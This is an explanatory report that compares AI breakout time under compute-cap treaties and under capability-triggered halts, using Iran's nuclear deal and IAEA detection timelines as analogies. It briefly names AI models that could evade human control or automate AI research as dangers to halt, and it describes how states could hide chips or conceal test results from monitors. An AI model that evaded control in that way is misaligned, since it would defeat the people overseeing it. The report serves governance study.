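# Breakout time under AI compute bans and under halts triggered by dangerous capabilities

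## What breakout time measures, and two ways to define an AI halt

Breakout time, a measure from nuclear arms control, is how long a country would need to obtain a forbidden weapon, or the ingredient of it that is hardest to get, after abandoning the agreement that forbids it. Negotiators relied on this measure in the talks that led to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. It also applies to proposals for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, where the question is how much time the other parties have left to respond once they discover that one of them is cheating.

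For AI, breakout time depends heavily on what the agreement restricts. Governments could limit the computing power used to build AI systems, regardless of what those systems can do. Or they could let development continue until a system shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities, then halt it. A state that breaks the first kind of agreement may still be far from dangerous capabilities, while a state that breaks the second starts from the point development had reached at the halt. Iran's nuclear program shows best why the starting point matters so much, because there are published figures for the distances involved.

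### The work in a bomb's worth of uranium

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which summarizes the framework reached in Lausanne in April 2015, defines Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would take to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in Iran's case it means uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235.

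Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers want 90 percent or more. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity is the number of centrifuges times the SWU each delivers in a year. Breakout time is the remaining work divided by that capacity.

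Most of the work of enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 percent comes at the low end of the scale. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium has 7 atoms of uranium-235. If it loses none of them, it has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent. It then has to remove another 105 to reach 20 percent, about 23 more to reach 60 percent, and just 4 more to reach 90 percent.

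Proper calculations also show that most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculates that making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes about 202 separative work units (SWU) when starting from natural uranium. Starting from 5 percent takes only 58 SWU, so reactor-grade uranium already embodies 71 percent of the work. For uranium at 20 percent, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) puts the share at about 90 percent. For uranium at 60 percent, the highest level at which Iran built up a stock, Holdren's figure is 97 percent. Robert Goldston, in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), gets 99 percent because he calculates for a final purity of 90 percent instead of 93.

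Uranium at several of these enrichment levels has civilian uses; some research reactors even run on fuel enriched above 90 percent. A state can therefore get very close to the line without crossing it, and then cross it quickly. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) describes a hypothetical secret plant with 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges, on a floor about twice the size of a hockey rink. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would need at least four months to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If Iran diverted some of its 20 or 60 percent material to the plant, it would need days or weeks.

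### A deal built around one year

The limits in the 2015 agreement make sense as terms in that division. The White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months when the framework was ready, and aimed to extend it to at least one year and keep it there for at least ten years. In a White House briefing archived by the American Presidency Project, a speaker for the American side said the constraints on centrifuges and research served that single objective.

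The final text, the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), usually goes by its initials, JCPOA. Iran concluded it in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Its main limits on enrichment were these:

- For ten years Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its first type, the IR-1. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the deal.
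- For fifteen years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, against a stock of about 10,000 kilograms.
- For the same fifteen years it would not enrich above 3.67 percent.

A short calculation roughly reproduces these numbers. Lincy and Milhollin put the output of an IR-1 at 0.8 SWU a year, and the work needed for one weapon, starting from natural uranium, at about 4,000 SWU. Before an interim agreement in late 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1s and held enough low-enriched uranium to yield half a dozen weapons after further enrichment. Ten thousand machines produce 8,000 SWU a year. Enriching that stock had already done about two-thirds of the work, which left about 1,300 SWU per weapon, or two months of running time. Under the deal, 5,060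 machines produce about 4,000 SWU a year, and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium is far too little for a weapon, so Iran would have had to start largely from natural uranium, which takes about a year.

The same calculation shows why the deal had to cut both the number of centrifuges and the stockpile. Breakout would take four months with 5,060 centrifuges and the old stockpile, and six months with 10,000 centrifuges and no stockpile. The negotiators also had to keep better centrifuges out of the plant because, according to Iran, its IR-6 does about ten times the work of an IR-1. Iran therefore agreed to enrich only with IR-1s at its Natanz plant for ten years, and to test its advanced models without accumulating enriched uranium.

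A second group of provisions addressed how soon a breakout would be detected, without changing the breakout time itself. Inspectors would have regular access to all of Iran's nuclear facilities. They would monitor its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotors for 20, which would make it harder to divert material and parts to a secret plant. If Iran failed to keep its commitments, the sanctions that the deal had lifted could be quickly reimposed.

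CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* estimates that the restrictions would have kept breakout time at a year until about 2026. The deal broke down long before then, and by March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

### Bombs and hidden plants

Breakout time in this sense ends when the uranium is pure enough, at which point it is still a gas. According to Lincy and Milhollin, the state still has to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine the metal into components, and have high explosives and a firing circuit that work with them. It can do much of this in parallel with enrichment, in small laboratories that inspectors would struggle to find. Holdren cites respectable estimates that fabricating weapons takes between a month and a year once the state has the material. A bomb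 that used uranium enriched to 60 percent to get the yield of a simple weapon-grade design would also be too heavy to deliver by missile.

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* adds an objection to counting only one bomb. A state that wanted better odds of success would plan to build several, which takes more material and time and gives others more chances to detect and block the effort. For all these reasons, the official figure is too pessimistic.

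It is also too optimistic because it assumes that the state uses plants the inspectors already know about. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thinks Iran is more likely to use covert facilities. Gary Samore, writing as director of the Crown Center at Brandeis University, treats this as a separate scenario called "sneak out"; this report calls it covert breakout, as opposed to overt breakout. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, lists among the misperceptions about the talks the belief that Iran would most likely race to build a bomb at its declared sites. The historical record supports Crisis Group if Lincy and Milhollin are right that no country has ever openly diverted inspected material and raced to a weapon. A state that tried would risk an attack on the sites it was using before it had anything to deter the attack with.

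American negotiators knew this, and their account of the 2015 framework, reproduced in The Iran Primer, lists four pathways to a bomb: two enrichment plants, a plutonium reactor, and "the covert pathway". The one-year target applied to enrichment at declared plants. To guard against a hidden plant, the deal relied on inspectors' access to suspicious sites and their monitoring of the supply chain, and no single number measures how well that would have worked.

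### Warning in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, plans its work around a related set of numbers. The first is the "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not physical minimums. Lincy and Milhollin assume 16 kilograms of uranium in a finished core, and they cite experts who think a moderately skilled team could manage with seven.

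The other numbers are times. The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming that it has already built and tested everything else:

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
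| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals in the last column come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which states that the time to detection should roughly match the time to conversion. The goals determine how often inspectors visit, and the agency may relax them for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. The two times match closely for most materials but not for metal. An inspector who meets the one-month goal for metal may arrive three weeks after the parts are finished, so monthly visits can't give useful warning.

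The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter based an argument on this in 1976. He expected that within about ten years many countries would be able to come within hours of a bomb without plainly breaking any promise. They would lawfully accumulate plutonium in civilian power programmes, and inspections designed to catch diversion would find none. Wohlstetter compared their position with that of the United States in the spring of 1947, when its few plutonium bombs lay in pieces, a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and no such team existed. Under the export rules of 1976, a country with no weapons could lawfully get closer to a working bomb than the United States had been in 1947.

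Wohlstetter focused on the form in which the rules let a country hold its plutonium. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and extracting it takes a heavily shielded plant that would have cost $75 million to $100 million at the time. Plutonium that a civilian plant has already separated needs about a week's work in a facility costing $1.4 million. Inspectors could count both stocks equally well, but only plutonium still in spent fuel left other governments time to respond to a violation. For Wohlstetter, better inspection was therefore not enough. The legal line had to be moved further from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to detect a country's approach and respond.

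Breakout time measures how quickly a state could act, but not whether it wants to. Wohlstetter did not think that being close to a bomb made a country build one. Early forecasts of a world full of nuclear powers had failed, in his view, because the forecasters looked at technical competence and neglected political will.

### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI agreement would deal with different ingredients. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights little by little until it performs well. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the system.

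In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as three technical inputs to this process. Training uses more compute than any other part of development, and frontier developers do it on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power.

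The arithmetic of AI breakout is close to that of enrichment. Chips correspond to centrifuges and FLOP to separative work, and a training run of a given size takes half as long on twice as many chips, provided the developer can keep them all in use. An existing model corresponds to the enriched stockpile. Developers routinely improve trained models with further training, so a state that holds the weights of a nearly dangerous model does not have to start from scratch.

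In other respects, breakout time is harder to define for AI. Thermodynamics fixes the separative work needed to produce a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, but the number of FLOP needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better methods and data. This algorithmic progress shortens breakout times even if nobody acquires more chips. Weights also differ from uranium in that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on this contrast, since data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while chips are physical objects that come from a highly concentrated supply chain. Finally, once a country has enough weapon-grade uranium, it still needs a month to a year to make a bomb. A trained model may need some refinement, but it has no comparable stage of metalwork and assembly.

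### Where an AI agreement could draw its line

A compute-keyed ban limits computing power, regardless of what the models trained with it can do. It can cap the size of a training run, the number of chips linked in a cluster, or the total stock of chips that a party may own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement of this type. Compute suits inspection because large data centres are hard to hide and chips can be counted, but it is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The difficulties that Sastry and colleagues list for compute governance include progress in algorithms and hardware, and specialised models that could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

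Under a capability-triggered halt, development continues until a model shows a capability on an agreed list, and then stops. The list might include giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without human researchers. Such an agreement is based directly on what models can do, and it restricts nothing until test results provide a concrete reason to. But it works only if somebody tests the right model soon enough and the other parties believe the result.

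Both regimes aim to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, meaning one able to do the harm that the agreement exists to prevent. Proposals differ on what that harm is, so they also differ on what breakout time measures. The time needed to build a model that can help design a pathogen differs from the time needed for one that can evade human control, much as the time needed to build one nuclear bomb differs from the time needed for five.

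The two regimes also differ in how far a violator starts from a dangerous model. A strict compute-based ban stops everyone at some distance from one, which a violator then has to cover. A capability-triggered halt begins, by definition, when at least one developer has trained a model that reaches the trigger. If the trigger is the dangerous capability, whoever holds the weights has a breakout time close to zero, and safety depends on securing or destroying the model. If the trigger is an earlier warning sign, the breakout time is the time needed to cover the distance from the sign to the dangerous capability. Holdren could use a formula to calculate the corresponding distance for uranium enriched to 60 percent, but no such formula exists for AI.

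Wohlstetter's problem applies here too, since every party would have reached the trigger lawfully. But a compute ban would not necessarily have a longer breakout time than a halt. If governments adopted a compute cap late, or set it high, large stocks of chips and strong models would remain, and the ban could have a shorter breakout time than a halt with a very early trigger.

### The time budget

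Three durations decide whether an agreement protects its members. The breakout time, *B*, runs from a state's decision to break the agreement until it has a dangerous model. The detection delay, *D*, runs from the start of the violation until other states know of it with enough confidence to act. The response delay, *R*, is the time those states need to decide on an answer and make it take effect. The time left to respond is *B* − *D*, and the agreement works only if

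*B* − *D* > *R*.

In a hypothetical case where the breakout time is 12 months, detection takes 3 months and a response takes 6, the other states have 9 months after detection to complete their response. If the permitted stock of chips grows until the breakout time falls to 8 months, only 5 months remain after detection, and the response comes a month too late. The states could fix this by detecting the violation 2 months sooner, or by preparing in advance so that the response takes 4 months instead of 6. Detecting a violation a month sooner or responding a month faster helps as much as lengthening the breakout time by a month.

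The subtraction assumes that the violation starts as soon as the state decides on it. If the state first spends half a year on lawful preparation, such as hiring people and writing software, it uses up part of its breakout time before there is anything to detect, so the real margin is smaller.

Violations can be overt or covert under either regime, which gives four cases.

| | Compute-keyed ban | Capability-triggered halt |
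|---|---|---|
| Overt breakout | The state expels inspectors and trains on its declared chips beyond the limit. | The state openly resumes development from the model that set off the halt, or from one close to it. |
| Covert breakout | The state trains on chips it has concealed, or disguises a forbidden run as permitted work. | The state goes on improving its model in secret, or hides test results so that the halt never begins. |

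In an overt breakout, the detection delay is close to zero, so nearly the whole breakout time is left for a response. But the violator can use every chip it has declared, so that time may be short. A covert violator usually has fewer chips and works more slowly, but late detection can leave other states less time to respond. Suppose the response delay is 6 months. An overt breakout that takes 7 months leaves just enough time. A covert one might take 20 months, but if other states detect it only after 16, they have 4 months left, which is too little.

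## The case for keeping every state far from a dangerous model

Supporters of compute bans think a government may one day try to cheat, and they want it to be far from a dangerous model when it starts. MIRI has developed this idea in the most detail. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text with commentary on each of its fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same limits.

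The dangerous model in this plan is artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want development to stop well before anyone can build one, while AI systems still cannot automate AI research. They think systems that can automate it might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

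The United States and China would govern the agreement together at first, but it has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the draft would forbid

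To build a dangerous model in breach of an agreement, a state has to acquire chips, connect them, find training methods that work and then train the model. The draft has a rule for each step.

| What the draft restricts | Rule | Step of a breakout that takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP | Training, since the violator has to cover the whole distance from the limit to a dangerous model |
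| Further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP | Improving a model the state already holds |
| Medium-sized runs | Subject to approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Testing methods before the main run |
| Chips outside declared sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents, or the same memory, in one cluster | Assembling a hidden cluster |
| Chip production | Tracking of every new AI chip from factory to data centre, with an optional cap on output | Acquiring more chips |
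| Research | Limits on work toward better training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips | Finding a cheaper way to train |

The limit on new runs is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10^25. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues set the limit at a level where they did not expect the methods of 2025 to produce dangerous models, and left some room for better methods.

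A limit on new training runs would achieve little if a state could keep training an old model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on further training.

Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP, a developer must show the coalition's staff its code and data and get written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector on site. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. A government therefore can't test a new method at medium scale in its declared data centres without foreigners watching.

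Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility or place its existing building under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the limits on training runs. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which the draft's commentary calls realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

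The fit is worse for existing models. On the same assumptions, 16 chips reach the 10^23 limit on further training in 73 days. A group that downloads a strong model could therefore break that rule on hardware that inspectors have no right to visit routinely. This is harder with the largest models, because 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

Chip production is easier to monitor than chip ownership because so few companies can make the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of those chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council may also cap annual production because, according to the article, excess capacity could enable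 a "rapid breakout".

The restrictions on research protect all the other numbers from algorithmic progress.

### An early first offence

Wohlstetter proposed moving the legal limit on plutonium further from the bomb, and the draft agreement does the same for AI. A government breaks the agreement if it conceals a cluster of more than 16 chips, diverts chips from a factory, or puts scientists to work on forbidden training methods, even if it is still far from training anything dangerous. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume it is aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to test the model or prove intent first.

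The point at which a violation begins can make a large difference to how much time other states have to stop a secret project. Suppose the project takes two years: one to gather chips and build a site, half a year to test methods, and half a year to train. Other states need nine months to notice a violation and six more to respond. Under the draft, the violation begins almost at once, so the response takes effect after about 15 months, nine months before the project would finish. Under a halt that begins only when a model shows a dangerous capability, gathering chips, testing methods and most of the training could be lawful. If only the last three months of training come after the trigger, the project finishes six months before other states notice a violation.

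Much of this advantage comes from making preparation illegal, and a trigger agreement could also require its members to declare their chips. But it would still let them train up to the trigger, so a violator would start from a stronger model than under a ban.

Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. If a model can already do catastrophic harm, or much of the work of AI research, anyone who runs it is a potential danger, so governments have to control the use of models as well as their training. Delay would also leave more chips to track and give governments more time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025.

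*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", supports the case against waiting for test results. It contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risks from a long record of accidents and known faults. Advanced AI systems are new and opaque, and they may fail in ways nobody has thought of. A test for dangerous capabilities finds only the dangers its designers had in mind. A compute limit takes effect before a developer trains the model, regardless of what the model would have been able to do.

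This is a good argument against relying on a list of known dangers, but it doesn't show where to set a compute limit. An unknown danger could also appear below 10^24 FLOP. The margin between the limit and the danger protects the parties, and they would have to guess its size. Most of the plan's mechanisms come from earlier MIRI research, and one of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. The plan therefore adds an argument to MIRI's case, but little independent evidence.

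### Runs, clusters and stocks

Limits on training runs, on clusters and on the total stock of chips affect breakout time differently. A limit on runs leaves in place the chips needed to break it. A limit on clusters outside declared sites slows secret training. Only a limit on the total stock also slows a government that is willing to break the rules openly.

The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed to give a rough sense of the difference. It assumes that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times the draft's limit, but the true figure is unknown. Large clusters may also run less efficiently than the table assumes.

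| H100-equivalents in use | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Monitoring lengthens a covert breakout because the violator can use only the chips it can hide. If inspectors and intelligence agencies would find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips but might miss one of 1,000, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take three years instead of four months. The violator could split its chips among several sites, but it would then need the distributed training methods that the draft forbids anyone to develop.

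An overt violator faces no such constraint. A government with 100,000 chips in a declared data centre can expel the inspectors, seize the chips if a company owns them, and train for twelve days. The cameras and seals would alert everyone else at once but would not slow the training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on enforcement.

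The Iran negotiators faced the same problem, which is why they cut the centrifuges and the stockpile instead of relying on inspections alone.

Some parts of the draft would delay an overt breakout a little. With 2025 methods, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so the coalition could insist on slow cables in data centres that only run models. A violator would then have to rewire those data centres before training there. The draft also allows for mechanisms on the chips that would let the Executive Council turn the chips off remotely. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to make such mechanisms secure against a capable state, plus more time to build them into new chips or add them to old ones.

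The draft leaves out two further-reaching measures that were considered. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently disable them, or put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them after a violation.

The agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that followed this rule would be very far from a dangerous model when it left, but one that meant to break out would have strong reasons to ignore it. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

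### Taking the chips away

The more direct way to make an overt breakout take longer is to leave the violator less to seize. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), published half a year before the draft, lists about 400 research questions for people who work on AI policy. Several concern breakout time, such as how long China or North Korea would need to make a chip like the H100 in secret, given what its chip industry can already do, how long it would take to build a hidden data centre, and how much a government could raise chip production by offering a trillion-dollar contract.

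Barnett and Scher also ask how countries could roll back their AI infrastructure in a way that others can verify, for example by dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories. Countries might have to roll back their models too, deleting any that can automate AI research and returning to weaker ones, because a state that kept such a model might be able to break out quickly even with little compute. Verifying this "appears difficult", they write. Deletion is harder to verify than the destruction of chips, because inspectors can't easily establish that nobody kept a copy of the model.

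The case also depends on how strong existing models are, because a violator would start from the best model it already has, which may be far stronger than anything it could train with 10^24 FLOP. The later governments sign an agreement, the closer states may already be to a dangerous model. Limits on training would only preserve the remaining distance, and restoring what was lost would require deleting models.

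Barnett and Scher do not estimate any of these times or say how long a breakout would need to take. They list the general problem of lengthening breakout time among those that may become tractable only in the future.

The most radical answer is for countries to decommission existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. A violator would then have to rebuild advanced chip manufacturing before it could train a large model. Scher and colleagues say this might take a country a decade or more, which would give others plenty of time to intervene, but they don't show how they arrived at that figure. It is plausible for a country that starts with nothing, because few companies make the critical machines. However, engineers would remember how those machines work, and China already has a domestic industry that produces some notable AI chips.

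Dismantling would also make hidden chips more important. With the declared stock gone, the violator's breakout time would depend on the chips it had hidden, and 10,000 of them would still get it to 10^26 FLOP in four months. But the hoard would shrink over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and there would be no new ones to replace them.

A milder option is to stop making new AI chips but keep using the old ones. Scher and colleagues mention it as a fallback if inspectors cannot monitor production. The stock would shrink as chips wore out, so overt breakouts would gradually take longer.

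The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for restricting the ingredient that takes longest to build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could defend two areas, and later only one. A nationwide defence needs interceptor missiles and large radars to direct them. The radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so a country that already had them in the right places could have added interceptors comparatively quickly.

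Both countries wanted early warning of an attack, so the treaty could not simply ban large radars. According to the commentary published with the text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, any new early-warning radars had to stand along each country's borders and face outward, so that they would not help defend points in the interior. The treaty also prohibited upgrading anti-aircraft missiles and their radars so that they could stop long-range missiles.

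Like those radars, AI chips have lawful uses and are slow to replace. But neither country had yet built the radars for a nationwide defence when the treaty took effect, so the treaty only had to forbid new ones in the wrong places. Under an AI agreement, the data centres and factories would already exist. In this respect the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent, since it obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

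Scher and colleagues nevertheless decided against dismantling. They think states can track chips and verify how owners use them, and they doubt that a longer breakout time is worth losing all AI chips. They also say their compromise between effectiveness and political feasibility may not be the best one. Under the draft, a covert breakout could take many years, while an overt one might take days or weeks once a large stock of chips exists. Against an overt breakout, members would depend almost entirely on how fast they could respond.

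### What a ban would cost

One objection is that the world would give up a great deal to prevent something that may never happen. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also think it might have to last for decades.

The proposal is designed to limit the damage these restrictions would cause. People could go on using existing models, and companies would still own their chips, though some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. The coalition could permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Members would also have access to AI chips that non-members would struggle to get, which gives governments a reason to join.

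The restrictions would still set general-purpose AI back heavily from the first day. Any new model would have to be trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4, and the research rules restrict the better methods that might make up the difference. Dismantling the chip supply would do far more harm, because it would also prevent most use of existing models.

The risk of extinction is the justification for giving up so much. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would be unacceptable, and that governments routinely take strict precautions against much smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents to that question put the chance lower.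 Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably decide that the restrictions aren't justified.

Even someone who accepts the 10 percent might prefer a shorter or later halt. Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superintelligence safe, and leaders could end it early if the problem proved easier than they feared.

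### Compute as a measure of danger

Critics can also object that the ban limits compute, which is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and they call compute "an available proxy".

Supporters of a compute ban defend it partly because states can agree on a number. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a warhead's danger depends on more than its yield. Rival governments can examine records and chips to settle whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. If they had to settle whether a model was dangerous, each would have a stake in the answer, and capability tests might not be good enough to decide it.

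Governments can also adjust the compute limit. The coalition's technical staff could test models trained within the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower the limits immediately for thirty days before the Executive Council had to approve the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose that regulators lower the limit when tests show that a model has reached a given level of general ability with less compute than the previous best. Because the tests are used to set the limit, it matters less if they miss a particular danger, provided that general ability is a fair guide to danger and the limit includes a generous margin.

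These answers deal reasonably well with a limit that gradually becomes outdated. They are weaker against a sudden change, such as a new approach to AI that needs few chips, because the first warning might be the dangerous model itself. If a developer can train such a model below the limit, it never has to break a rule on the size of runs, so the agreement gives no protection time.

The same weakness applies to models that already exist. The draft restricts training much more tightly than use, on the assumption that people can run existing models without bringing superintelligence much closer. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true but warned that it could change. Governments that took up the draft in late 2026 would have to check the assumption again for the much more capable models available by then. If it no longer held, they would also have to control what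 people do with models, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive measures than those in the draft.

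## The case for halting only when a dangerous capability appears

A ban on large training runs stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it misses any dangerous model that a developer can train with little compute. In principle, a halt triggered by dangerous capabilities avoids both errors because it depends on what a model can do. It also lets everyone keep benefiting from new AI systems until the halt begins.

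In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) roughly estimates how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die in an average year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk that something unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ruins humanity's future. If a safe superintelligence would end both risks, the delay must lower the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to improve civilisation's chance of survival, or by close to 1 point to save lives among people alive today.

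Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years, so on these numbers a halt of some length is worthwhile, unless the research makes no progress during it. In a five-year halt without progress, people alive today would face about a 4 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrived and would gain nothing from the delay.

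Safety research may get further during a halt if the relevant models already exist. If governments had stopped AI development before 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models, safety researchers would have spent the halt studying systems that hardly anyone uses now. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a halt is to make time for alignment research on real AI systems, meaning research on how to make an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. AI systems could do much of this work, which would help because human specialists are few and slow.

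However, a model that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and Scher and colleagues want to halt development before models can do that. A halt triggered late enough to get the most alignment help from AI would therefore leave the smallest gap between existing models and a dangerous one.

A trigger may also be easier to agree on, because a government that doubts the danger gives up little until a test proves it wrong. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco for pacing AI, or choosing the speed of development and adjusting it to the risks. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder if the country later had to resume from a worse position. Carlsmith expects less support for halts without a serious plan for ending them.

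But a promise to stop later is hard to believe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that a company that accepts losses to slow down now shows others that it is serious. If everyone waits for a trigger, it may come unexpectedly and leave too little time to coordinate. Governments could avoid the rush by signing a conditional treaty in advance, but they would have to sign before seeing the evidence that was supposed to persuade them.

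### From company promises to treaties

Most triggers adopted so far apply only to companies. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will not proceed with it until specified safeguards are in place. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These promises are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

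Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to put stronger rules into law. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The outline for a law in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, has five parts:

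- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of new models to build their successors.
- The government would pace the frontier as a whole.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the clauses that come closest to a capability-triggered halt. Under these clauses, the government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security.

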